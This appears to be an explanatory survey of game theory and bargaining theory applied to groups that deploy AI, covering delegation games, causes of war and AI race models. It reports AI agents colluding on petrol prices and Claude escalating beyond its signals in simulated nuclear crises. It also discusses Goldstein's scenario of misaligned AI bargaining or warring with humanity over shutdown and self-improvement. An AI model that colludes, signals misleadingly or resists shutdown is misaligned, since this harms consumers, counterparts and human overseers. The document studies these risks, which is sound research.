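# Conflict and cooperation among groups that deploy AI systems: bargaining theory, collective choice and governance

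## Groups, the AI systems that act for them, and the games between them

Companies, governments and other organisations increasingly hand decisions to AI systems, which then have to deal with other organisations' systems. Some of these encounters are routine. AI agents already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals at scale, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Others could be grave, as when rival states rely on AI to advise their commanders. The study of conflict and cooperation among such groups concerns whether these encounters end in a deal or in waste and fighting, and which rules and institutions change the outcome. Most of its tools are older than AI and come from game theory (the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide), economics, law and the study of war.

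Most technical work on AI safety has been about making one system do what one person or organisation wants. Success at this would not resolve conflicts between groups, because groups want different things and systems that serve them faithfully will pursue those things.

### A dispute over hospital bills

American hospitals use AI to code treatments and send bills, while insurers use AI to review the bills and refuse some of them. Each side complains about the other's software. Emerson (2026), in *Hospitals say they’re losing the AI billing war*, reports a Blue Cross Blue Shield study that estimated AI-assisted coding had added $942 million in costs through 2025. LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, reports the toolmakers' reply that the billing system is at fault. The $942 million estimate comes from the insurers' side, so it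 does little to settle who is to blame. KFF's *The AI Arms Race in Administrative Health Care* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether any of this lowers what the country spends or only speeds up the dispute over who gets the money.

The hospital and the insurer are principals, meaning people or groups on whose behalf an AI system acts. Their two pieces of software are agents, meaning systems that act for a principal with some independence. Suppose each agent can be either restrained or aggressive. A restrained billing agent codes only what the records plainly support, and a restrained review agent pays ordinary claims without contesting them. An aggressive agent presses every doubtful case in its principal's favor. Each principal receives a payoff, a number that represents how good the outcome is for it overall.

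Invented payoffs can illustrate the problem. If both agents show restraint, each principal gets 3. If one is aggressive and the other restrained, the aggressor's principal gets 5 and the other principal gets 0. If both are aggressive, each principal gets 1, because the gains cancel out but each principal still has to pay for software, appeals and staff.

Suppose each agent chooses its actions to maximize its own principal's payoff. If the insurer's agent is restrained, the hospital's agent gets 5 from aggression and 3 from restraint. If the insurer's agent is aggressive, the hospital's agent gets 1 from aggression and 0 from restraint. Aggression is better in both cases, and the insurer's agent faces the same payoffs, so both agents are aggressive and each principal ends up with 1. That outcome is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone. Yet moving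 from 1 each to 3 each would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Both principals lose even though neither agent has made a mistake or betrayed anyone.

Both principals would have done better with less loyal agents that maximized the sum of the two payoffs. Restraint yields a total of 6 rather than 5 against a restrained opponent, and 5 rather than 2 against an aggressive one. Both agents would therefore show restraint, and each principal would get 3. But each principal would then be tempted to switch to a loyal agent and get 5, so the principals would face the same dilemma in choosing their agents that loyal agents face in choosing how to act.

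### Three standard games

Game theorists call the hospital game a prisoner's dilemma. It models any situation, such as overfishing, an arms race or a price war, in which each party gains by taking advantage of the others whatever they do, but all end up worse off when everyone does it than if none did. Two other games recur in this subject. In the table, the first number in each pair is the first player's payoff.

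| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma (restrain or press) | Chicken (yield or hold firm) | Pure coordination (left or right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take the first option | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| First player takes the first, second player the second | 0, 5 | 1, 5 | 0, 0 |
| First player takes the second, second player the first | 5, 0 | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Both take the second option | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

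Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that the two lowest payoffs are swapped, so a clash is worse than giving way. The best reply to firmness is therefore to yield, and there are two equilibria in which one side yields and the other holds firm. Each side prefers the one in which the other yields. In a third equilibrium, each side holds firm at random with probability 2/3. The two then collide in 4 cases out of 9, and each earns 5/3 on average, well below the 3 each would get if both yielded. Chicken models crises such as two armies facing each other at a border, or two companies in a ruinous lawsuit that neither will drop first.

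In a pure coordination game, the players' interests do not conflict. For example, two drivers must keep to the same side of the road, or two programs must use the same message format, and either option works as long as both use it. The difficulty is predicting which option the other will choose.

### One principal or many, one system or many

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, classify delegation by whether it involves one or several human stakeholders and one or several AI systems, in that order. One person with one assistant is single/single delegation. A company that runs a fleet of warehouse robots is single/multi, and several states that share one system are multi/single. Hospitals and insurers with rival software are multi/multi. An institution counts as a single human stakeholder if its members agree well enough to act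 as one. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that it is an open research question when institutions meet this condition. A hospital whose doctors and finance office disagree about medical coding might not.

They argue that the single/single case is unlikely to last once a system is powerful. The number of principals can grow because outsiders will want a share in controlling the system, and because its creators may disagree over its use, particularly if they never expected to succeed and so never discussed it. The number of systems can also grow, since the creators can earn money by selling copies and rival laboratories have strong reasons to build their own version.

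Some history suggests that it could be enough to solve the single/single case first and leave the rest to ordinary diplomacy. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, and engineers have run the internet's basic protocols by rough consensus with no formal hierarchy. Critch and Krueger give two counterexamples. One is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which arose from the trading algorithms of competing firms. The other is the First World War, in which generals had machine guns and mustard gas before they had developed tactics for them. The cases differ mostly in how much time people had to respond. Fourteen years is quick for a treaty but too slow for an event that happens in an afternoon. Critch and Krueger do not predict which pattern AI will follow. They argue only that it is wise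 to study the multi/multi case before the world needs the answers. Their own worry is human extinction, but their argument also applies when the stakes are smaller.

They add that progress on the single/single problem can do harm. The research is useful, because understanding one system helps in understanding many, but products built on it may not help. A breakthrough that makes systems reliably obedient gives many owners a reason to deploy them at once, when the designers have tested each system only with its owner and never with the other systems. The billing tools fit this pattern. A hospital can judge whether its tool brings in revenue, but it can't learn from that what will happen once the insurer buys one too.

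### Measuring what goes wrong

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, gave this idea a mathematical form. A delegation game, as they define it, has two payoff tables over the same set of moves. One table holds the payoffs that the agents pursue, and the other holds what each outcome is worth to the principals. Only the agents move, and each principal has exactly one agent. A failure between a principal and its own agent is a failure of control, and a failure between the agents is one of cooperation. Either can come from the agents' goals (alignment) or from their competence (capability). That makes four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

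- Individual alignment compares an agent's payoffs with its principal's. Doubling every payoff, or adding 10 to each, leaves preferences as they were, so Sourbut and colleagues first put all payoffs on a common scale: they subtract a central value and divide by a measure of overall size. Alignment is 1 minus half the distance between the two rescaled sets of payoffs. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences 0.
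- Individual capability is how well an agent responds to whatever the others are doing. An agent that always finds its best reply scores 1, and one that can do no better than its worst reply scores 0.
- Collective alignment is 1 minus the average distance between each agent's rescaled payoffs and those of an imaginary agent that pursues the welfare of the whole group. Agents with larger stakes count for more in the average.
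- Collective capability, for agents that make no individual errors, is the share of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best joint outcome that they manage to close.

In the hospital game, the two loyal agents score a perfect 1 on both individual alignment and individual capability. Their collective capability is 0 because they reach the only equilibrium and close none of the gap. Under the scaling Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments, their collective alignment is about 0.08. The agents that pursued the sum of the payoffs, and left both principals with 3, would score only about 0.45 on individual alignment.

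The loss can be far worse than in this example. Sourbut and colleagues prove that principals can lose almost everything at stake when their perfectly controlled agents play a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side gets 0.99 if both show restraint and 0.01 if both are aggressive, while a lone aggressor gets 1 and its victim gets 0. Aggression is still the better reply to either move, by 0.01, so both sides choose it and each gets 0.01 instead of 0.99, a loss of 98 per cent of the range of possible payoffs.

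The problem persists even when the agents' goals are nearly identical. The proof uses a version of the traveller's dilemma. In the familiar form, an airline has lost two identical suitcases and asks each owner to name a value between 2 and 100. It pays both owners the lower figure, plus 2 for whoever named it and minus 2 for the other. Both would be happy with 100, but if one claims 100, the other gains slightly by claiming 99. The same reasoning favours 98 over 99, and so on until both claim 2. As the range of possible claims grows, the travellers' interests become almost the same, yet the only equilibrium still loses nearly all the value.

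The main theorem puts an upper limit on how far the principals' average payoff falls short of the best possible. In words:

*shortfall ≤ misalignment + r × [individual errors + (1 − collective capability) × (best outcome − worst equilibrium)] + miscalibration*

Here *r* converts the agents' units into the principals'. In the hospital game, misalignment, errors and miscalibration are all zero, *r* is 1 and collective capability is 0. This leaves 3 − 1 = 2, which is exactly what each principal loses.

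Miscalibration can persist even when everything else is perfect. Loyal agents that cooperate perfectly will reach an outcome that allows no Pareto improvement, but there are usually many such outcomes, and they favour different principals. In the paper's running example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road. The second passenger has three times as much at stake as the first, but the two cars' own payoffs are equal in size. Even if each car ranked the outcomes as its passenger does, a pair that maximised the sum of the cars' payoffs would give the first passenger three times too much weight. Alignment does not determine how gains should be divided, so somebody has to decide what the right weights are.

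The theorem shows that each kind of failure can occur while the other measures look fine, but it is less informative about remedies. Collective capability is defined by the result the agents achieve, whether through promises, conversation, norms or institutions, so a high score shows that the agents cooperated but not how. Sourbut and colleagues make the related point that in a true prisoner's dilemma there is nothing to do but defect, and that agents with better means of cooperating would not be facing a true one.

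In their simulations, they generated random games with about ten outcomes each, held three measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth. Consistent with the theory, the principals' welfare rose with every measure, and low collective alignment limited how high it could go. Alignment was much easier to estimate from observed play than capability, since an observer who watches agents of fixed skill may never see the outcomes they missed. This is a problem for auditing real systems this way.

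### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether cooperation between them is desirable.

Miscoordination occurs when agents want the same thing but fail to achieve it together, as can happen in a pure coordination game. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Hammond and colleagues expect this kind of failure to become rarer as systems get better at communicating.

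They are less hopeful about conflict, because it arises from incentives, which more capable agents may pursue harder. They define conflict broadly, as any outcome in which parties with partly different goals miss a Pareto improvement. This includes wars, lawsuits and the depletion of a shared fishery. Their example of the last kind is GovSim, a test in which Piatti and colleagues had 15 language models manage fish stocks, pastures and pollution. Even with the best models, the shared resource survived in only 54 per cent of cases. The hospital game is also a conflict by this definition. There are several reasons why parties fail to reach a deal that would benefit them both.

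Collusion is cooperation that harms outsiders whom competition was meant to benefit. Pricing algorithms began to spread widely among German petrol stations in 2017, and Assad and colleagues found that adopting them raised profit margins by 28 per cent where two stations shared a local market. The evidence is indirect because it shows higher margins but no observed agreement. Hammond and colleagues still read it as a strong sign that the algorithms had adapted to keep prices up.

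Two petrol stations can face the same payoffs as the players in the hospital game, with restraint meaning a high price and aggression meaning a price cut. Moving from 1 each to 3 each is still a Pareto improvement for the stations, but drivers, whose payoffs are not in the table, pay more. The same could happen in health care. If hospitals and insurers ended their conflict by agreeing on higher bills and passing the cost on in premiums, the people who pay the premiums would be worse off.

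## Why groups fight when a deal would serve both better

The hospital and the insurer got 1 each because they chose their actions separately. In practice, rivals can usually talk before they fight, so it is odd that they ever pass up a deal that would leave both better off. Political scientists have studied this problem most closely in war. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gave it its standard form. Both sides lose something in a war, so both would do better to agree beforehand on the division it would produce and keep what the fighting would have destroyed.

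Fearon found that several familiar explanations for war don't show why states fight when a deal would serve both better. No world government stops states from using force, but that doesn't explain why they fail to settle. Each side may expect to gain more from war than it loses, but that isn't a sufficient explanation either, because a deal might give both sides even more.

### The bargaining range

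Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes everything, A wins with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 regardless of who wins. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. These values are the disagreement point, meaning what each side gets if they reach no deal.

A will take any share above 50, and B will take any share above 30, which leaves A less than 70. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to fighting, and these splits make up the bargaining range. If the stake is scaled to 1, the range runs from *p − c*<sub>A</sub> to *p + c*<sub>B</sub>, where *p* is A's chance of winning and the *c*'s are the two sides' costs of fighting. A stronger A moves the range upwards without changing its width, which depends only on the combined costs, here 20. Ways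 of fighting that lower these costs, such as sending machines in place of soldiers, would therefore leave less room for a deal.

Fearon's result rests on three assumptions: there is a true probability that A would win, neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and the parties can divide the stake. The parties don't have to be states. Fearon points out that economists had explained costly lawsuits in much the same way.

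### Private information

Now suppose B's cost of fighting is either 10 or 40. B knows which, but A knows only that the two are equally likely. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights. If the cost is 10, fighting is worth 30 to B, so it will concede up to 70. If the cost is 40, fighting is worth nothing, so B will concede everything.

| A's demand | If B's cost is 10 | If B's cost is 40 | A's average |
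|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | B accepts, A gets 70 | B accepts, A gets 70 | 70 |
| 100 | B fights, A gets 50 | B accepts, A gets 100 | 75 |

Demanding 70 is safe, but demanding 100 gets A more on average, so A demands 100 and a fight breaks out half the time. (A weak B is indifferent between accepting 100 and fighting, but it would accept 99, and A would still average 74.5.) A has made no mistake, because the gamble is worth taking whenever A thinks the chance that B is weak is above 40 per cent. On average, A gains 5 from the gamble and B loses 15.

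B can't prevent this by telling A its cost. Suppose A would believe B's claim that its cost was 10, and cut its demand to 70. B would then make that claim even if its cost were 40, because it would keep 30 instead of nothing. A knows this, so it ignores the claim. In Fearon's example from July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". A signal is convincing only if a less determined state would hesitate to send it. Such signals, which include mobilising troops, often carry a risk of war themselves.

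The two sides may also disagree about who would win. In the first example, suppose A puts its own chance at 0.6 but B puts A's chance at 0.3. A insists on at least 50 and B on at least 60, so no split of 100 satisfies both. With combined costs of 20, no split is acceptable to both once A's estimate exceeds B's by more than 20 percentage points. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence but could not use it to persuade Russia, because Russia had no reason to believe claims about the quality of Japanese forces, and revealing the war plan would have spoiled it.

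The theory is better at identifying dangerous situations than at predicting wars. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining an individual war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example above, an observer who knows everything A knows can say only that war is as likely as not.

AI will probably make strength harder to judge, so each side in a confrontation could expect to win. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that nobody can count AI capability the way inspectors count missiles, and that existing measurements are imprecise and often wrong. A state may also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers have already compromised its systems.

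AI agents can also be misleading about their intentions. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put language models in charge of opposing states in simulated nuclear crises. At low levels of escalation, 84 per cent of the time Anthropic's Claude did what it had signalled. At middle levels, 70 per cent of the time it went further than it had signalled. An opponent who had learned to trust its early signals would have been badly misled later. Nothing real was at stake, but the results give little reason to expect that more skilful agents will be more candid. Hammond and colleagues trace such failures to incentives to keep information private, not to a lack of skill.

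Better inspection could help. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI might monitor arms control agreements and reduce the misperceptions that distort human judgement. But inspection can expose military secrets along with the facts it is meant to check. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that this trade-off is a primary cause of failure in arms control, but suggests that states could ease it by keeping the computers that train the most advanced systems separate from those that run military ones. A trusted mediator might also learn secrets without passing them on. Inspecting software would in any case reveal more about what a system can do than about how much its owner would lose by fighting, which is what B was hiding in the example. If B had told its agent the worst terms it would accept, B would have a strong reason not to let anyone inspect the agent.

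### Promises that will not hold

Groups can also fight when neither is hiding anything. Suppose 100 is at stake now and another 300 later, and both sides know that A's chance of winning a war will fall from 0.6 now to 0.2 by then. A war now would settle how both amounts are divided. If fighting costs A 10, fighting now is worth 0.6 × 400 − 10 = 230 to A.

B would like to buy A off. It can hand over the whole 100 now and promise A a share of the 300 later. But B could then fight and expect 0.8 × 300 − 10 = 230, so it will never leave A more than 70. A attacks because B can credibly offer it only 100 + 70 = 170 to keep the peace.

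This is a commitment problem. Fighting now is worth only 150 to B, so any settlement that gave A between 230 and 250 of the total would leave both better off than fighting now. To give A 240, B would have to give up 140 later and keep 160, when it could expect 230 from fighting at that point. Both sides can see today that B would break a promise to give up the 140. Fearon stresses that A need not think B wicked or expect B to attack. A fears the peace terms it will have to accept once B is stronger.

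Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found a general condition behind many cases of this kind. Leaving aside any discounting of the future, bargaining breaks down when

*rise in what the growing side can secure by force > total value − what the two sides can secure by force today*

The right-hand side is the surplus that peace saves. In the example, B can secure 150 today and 230 later, a rise of 80, but the surplus is only 400 − 230 − 150 = 20. If A's chance had declined more slowly, to only 0.4, B could have credibly left A up to 130 later, and peace would have matched the 230 that A expected from war.

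Powell showed that the same condition covers the advantage of striking first. If two sides are contesting a single stake worth 100 and fighting costs each of them 10, A might win with probability 0.75 if it attacks first but only 0.45 if B does. A then needs at least 65 to refrain from attacking and B needs at least 45, which adds up to 110, more than the stake is worth. A side that keeps negotiating gives the other a chance to strike first, which has the same effect as a sudden shift in power.

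A third version arises when the disputed thing is a source of strength, such as high ground on a border. Each concession weakens the side that makes it and encourages the other side to demand more. Fearon later proved that this need not cause war if every small concession shifts power only slightly. The danger comes from sudden jumps in power, which Powell calculates must be fairly large. If fighting destroys a fifth of the stake, one side's chance of winning has to jump by at least 25 percentage points before war is certain.

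Powell argues that commitment problems deserve more attention, partly on the evidence of long wars. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and by then the fighters usually know each other's strength and resolve well. Hidden information explains the start of such wars better than their length. It also fits poorly with Britain's path to war in 1939, because British leaders became more willing to fight as they became more certain of what Hitler wanted.

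AI could produce unusually fast shifts in power because AI systems can help build their successors. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a 2025 forum post, argues that both of Fearon's main causes, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine what the United States could do to reassure rivals who fear such an outcome. They identify two obstacles. A penalty that seems large today may be trivial compared with what a country could gain once it dominates the others, and the leaders who make a promise may change their minds or lose office before the time comes to keep it.

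The shift may not be so large. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon, writing in 2025, thought countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. Others expect espionage to erase any lead quickly. Patell and Guest add that this kind of doubt makes reassurance easier, and the example supports them. If A thinks there is only an even chance that its position will worsen, the most it can expect from peace is 100 + ½ × 70 + ½ × 190 = 230, where 190 is the most B would concede later if A's chance of winning stayed at 0.6. A expects the same from war, so a peaceful deal becomes possible again if A thinks the shift is any less likely than that. Uncertainty about the shift can therefore prevent a fight, even though uncertainty about a rival's private information can cause one.

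AI might also give groups stronger ways to commit, such as agents that can prove to each other how they will act. The proof also has to cover what the principal will do. If B could replace its agent after B became stronger, the agent's promise to hand over 140 would be no more credible than B's own.

### Stakes that cannot be divided

Fearon's third cause, which he thought logically possible but less convincing, was a stake that the parties cannot split, such as the Spanish throne. But most disputes involve many issues, and the side that gives way on one can receive money or concessions on another. The parties can also hold a lottery, as Mafia bosses have done to allocate building contracts among families.

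Powell took the lottery idea further and concluded that indivisibility is not a separate cause of fighting. If A and B draw lots for the prize of 100, with a 0.6 chance for A, the draw is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, against 50 and 30 from fighting. A better deal therefore exists even when nobody can divide the prize. But if A loses the draw, it has nothing and could still expect 50 from a war, so it has reason to fight anyway. Powell compares this with arbitration, which saves the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot then go to court. Fearon's three causes thus reduce to two, private information and commitment problems.

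### Clifton's agenda for AI systems

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) is the most systematic attempt to apply these ideas to AI. It is a research agenda, so it offers mainly questions and possible methods rather than findings. It is about AI whose effects rival those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, and Clifton worries that the losses from failed bargains will grow as the parties become more powerful. Clifton expects AI to change, in particular, how well parties can commit themselves, whether they can modify themselves or create successors, and how accurately they can predict each other.

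Clifton turns Powell's lottery into a proposal. Two countries that trust the same war simulator could let one simulated war decide who gets a territory, and avoid fighting a real one. This assumes that they already agree on the odds, or on a simulator that will supply them, and that the loser will honour the result, so the proposal doesn't remove either of the main causes of fighting.

A theorem by Fey and Ramsay, which Clifton discusses, shows how hard the first condition is to meet. If two sides each know their own strength but not the other's, and both know what a war would cost, a settlement that always avoids war exists only if war is costly enough. This is because the settlement must offer each side enough to accept even if that side is strong. Suppose the sides are dividing something worth 100, each is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong side beats a weak one 80 per cent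 of the time, and equals have even chances. A strong side then expects to win 65 per cent of the time. If war costs each side 10, a strong side will reject anything less than 55, and two strong sides would need 110 between them. A settlement can guarantee peace only if war costs each side at least 15.

Clifton warns that a greater ability to make binding threats could be harmful. In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so both have reason to do it first. Transparency helps if it lets each side catch the other preparing such a move, but it also makes the move worthwhile, because throwing away the wheel works only if the other driver can see it. One remedy Clifton suggests is to commit to carrying out a threat only if the other side refuses a specified split that is better for both than risking a clash. This fails if the two sides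 commit to different splits. Clifton leaves open whether research on commitment might itself make threats more effective.

### Would AI and humanity go to war?

So far AI systems have acted for human groups. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to AI systems that are parties in their own right. He assumes that these systems would have goals that conflict with ours, reason strategically, and have roughly as much power as humanity. He bases the first assumption on the difficulty of alignment and the usefulness of power and resources for almost any goal. The argument applies only when power is roughly equal, because far weaker systems would pose little threat, and far stronger ones would have no more need to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants.

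Goldstein then has to show that the AI systems could act together. He suggests that they could pool money, vote online and eventually form a government. He doesn't think a government is necessary, since most wars today are civil wars and rebels often manage with looser organisation. It seems reasonable that AI systems could cooperate in these ways, but this gives little indication of how likely different systems are to side with each other when people have trained and deployed them for opposing purposes.

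Conflicting goals are not enough for war, because the bargaining range would still exist. Goldstein therefore argues that both sides would misjudge their chances. Scores on AI tests do not translate into odds of victory, there would be no earlier wars to learn from, and the systems' reasoning is opaque even to their makers. He recognises that these points show only that the odds would be hard to estimate, and that two ignorant parties may still agree. So he adds that AI and humans may analyse evidence differently, that people may not take the threat from AI seriously, and that both sides would have reason to bluff. His argument depends on these additional points, which are less certain than the difficulty of measurement.

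The argument's next step, about shifts in power, is its strongest. AI systems improve with more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may come to improve themselves. Two of the most likely subjects of negotiation are whether AI may improve itself and whether people may switch it off, and any compromise on these changes each party's strength in the next round. But the argument also requires the parties to have roughly equal power, and rapid growth would shorten the period in which they do.

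Goldstein's last premise is that the two sides would lack focal points. These are conspicuous lines, such as rivers or the ban on poison gas, that let enemies limit a war without negotiating. An AI may have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in return for it sparing theirs. Goldstein models the choice as a game in which each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total war. If only one side shows restraint, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is then the better choice only if the other side is more likely than not to show it too. As Goldstein says, the lack of focal points is a reason for wars to escalate. It is a weaker reason for them to start, because a war that both sides expect to be total is more destructive, and greater expected losses widen the bargaining range.

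He concludes that the risk of war is significant, without putting a number on it. Based on his premises, he proposes measuring capabilities better, capping their growth, and creating more symmetry between the two sides, perhaps by giving AI a territory such as Antarctica. He also suggests trade and a place for AI in democratic institutions. Several of these measures would give power to AI systems, so by his own reasoning they could create the commitment problem he wants to avoid.

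### Leaders, mistakes and third parties

The basic model treats each side as a single calculating actor, but leaders often decide on wars in which other people bear the losses. Fearon thought this very important in practice but set it aside. In the first example, if A's leaders escape the loss of 10 from fighting, the range of deals both sides would accept shrinks from 50–70 to 60–70. If B's leaders escape theirs too, only the exact 60–40 split remains. The range vanishes only if someone gains from the fighting itself, such as a government that would lose office if it settled. Powell models this case and finds another commitment problem, this one inside the country. The government's opponents would gain by promising it a good share after a peaceful settlement, but they could break that promise once in power.

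Another objection is that people make mistakes. Fearon accepted that two military staffs with the same facts could reach different conclusions because war is complex, but he did not count this as a fully rational explanation. *The puzzle of war* adds irrational leaders and unreasonable preferences to Fearon's two main causes. Clifton points out that people in experiments commonly reject unfair splits even when rejection leaves them with nothing, so a human B might refuse the 31 that the model predicts it would accept.

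AI may soon matter here because it could increasingly inform states' decisions to use force, as Erskine and Miller (2026) describe in *Computer says, “war”*. It might make those decisions calmer, but Rendall and colleagues warn that it could also inherit its designers' biases, miss things that people grasp intuitively, and be manipulated by an enemy. Two states that gave the same evidence to different AI systems could still get estimates more than 20 points apart.

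The theory is weakest when there are more than two sides. Powell's condition applies only roughly to his own three-player case. Some division is still better for everyone than a war of all against all, but two parties may prefer to combine against the third. Suppose three equal powers share 100, and any two can defeat the other at a combined cost of 20. Each pair can then secure 80 by attacking, so a stable split must give every pair at least 80, which would require a total of 120. Whatever the three agree, some pair can do better by breaking the agreement, provided its members trust each other to share what they win. Clifton acknowledges the apparent advantage of a single dominant power, which would have no such rivals. But scholars of international relations have long disagreed about which distribution of power is safest, and Clifton leaves open whether concentrating AI capability would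 reduce the risk.

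## Races to build stronger AI, and attacks to stop a rival

In the examples so far, shifts in power came from outside the dispute, but in a race the parties cause them. A race is a contest in which finishing first is worth so much more than finishing second that each side will give something up for speed. Ordinary competition is milder, since two airlines on the same route can both make money and passengers gain from the rivalry. Developers racing to build very powerful AI may give up precautions, and an accident could hurt people who had no part in the race.

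The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed a related problem in his 1978 article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*. A state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too, even if all of them would have been content with no weapons. Fear alone can cause this, even when there is no prize to win. Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI seems to meet the second condition, since a system that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair or exploit them.

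### When skipping precautions pays

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100. If both take precautions, each has an even chance of winning and there is no risk of disaster. If only one skips precautions, its chance of winning rises to 3/4. If both skip them, their chances are even. Whenever a developer that skipped precautions wins, there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with 0. Whether a developer gains by skipping precautions also depends on how much it would value a rival's win without a disaster.

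| Choices | Rival's safe win is worth 20 | Rival's safe win is worth 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 60 each | 80 each |
| One careless | 65 for the careless one, 37 for the other | 75 for the careless one, 61 for the other |
| Both careless | 48 each | 64 each |

In the middle column, a careless developer with a careful rival gets 0.75 × 0.8 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 65, more than the 60 it would get by being careful. It also does better by being careless if its rival is careless, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both are careless and get 48.

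In the right-hand column, a developer's best reply to a careful rival is to be careful too, so mutual care is stable. Mutual carelessness is also stable, because a developer that expects a careless rival gets 64 by being careless and only 61 by being careful. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, and it has the same structure as Jervis's problem. Each developer should be careful if it thinks the other is more than 37.5 per cent likely to be careful. The technology and the odds are the same in both columns. With these numbers, mutual care becomes stable once a rival's win is worth at least 40, and above 75 a developer should be careful whatever its rival does.

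### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013; journal version 2016) let the level of precaution vary in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. It then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, and a disaster at 0.

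Surprisingly, the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about capabilities. For two teams with maximum enmity and µ = 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows even its own capability. Giving up a little safety raises a team's chance of winning, but it also adds danger in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, and the two effects cancel. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 1/3, because weak teams give up safety to improve their chance of winning. If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the risk is 5/12. The leader must then set its safety no higher than its lead, or the second team could overtake it by giving up more safety. For example, a leader that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

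Halving enmity in this example cuts the risk under full information from 42 to 23 per cent. Extra competitors usually raise the risk. When no team has any information, going from two teams to five raises it from zero to 60 per cent. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns, though only programmes close enough to win would matter in the model.

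More knowledge can lower the risk. If enmity and µ are both 0.5, so that corner-cutting counts for more than skill, the risk is 78 per cent when teams know only their own capability and 67 per cent when they know everyone's. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so the best performer is no longer certain to win. Knowing a rival's position can reveal a gap too wide to be worth competing over, or one so narrow that both sides cut corners. In this model, the second effect outweighs the first only when small leads are decisive. In the paper's main illustration, this happens once giving up a tenth of full safety would raise a team's chance of winning from 50 to about 65 per cent.

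Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical cases are less convincing than their mathematics. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union had a large lead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers suggest that the United States might have held back if Khrushchev had proved his claim. But the Soviet Union did prove that it could launch a satellite, and the United States hurried to catch up. They explain this by classing the space race as close, which is much easier to judge afterwards.

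The side that has fallen behind may be the more dangerous one. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states choose when to deploy a technology that they don't yet fully understand. A laggard waits if it is weak or only moderately hostile, but a capable and very hostile one gambles on deploying early, so the shared risk falls if that laggard catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds without knowing when the game would end, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice.

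Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that safer technology can increase the overall danger, because states may then use versions they would otherwise have avoided. This can also happen in the table's middle column. If careless development carried a 30 per cent chance of disaster, a careless developer facing a careful one would get 57.5, less than the 60 it would get by taking care, so mutual care would be stable. If engineers then cut that chance to 20 per cent, both developers would skip precautions, and the risk of disaster would rise from zero to 20 per cent.

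### Racing when each side can respond

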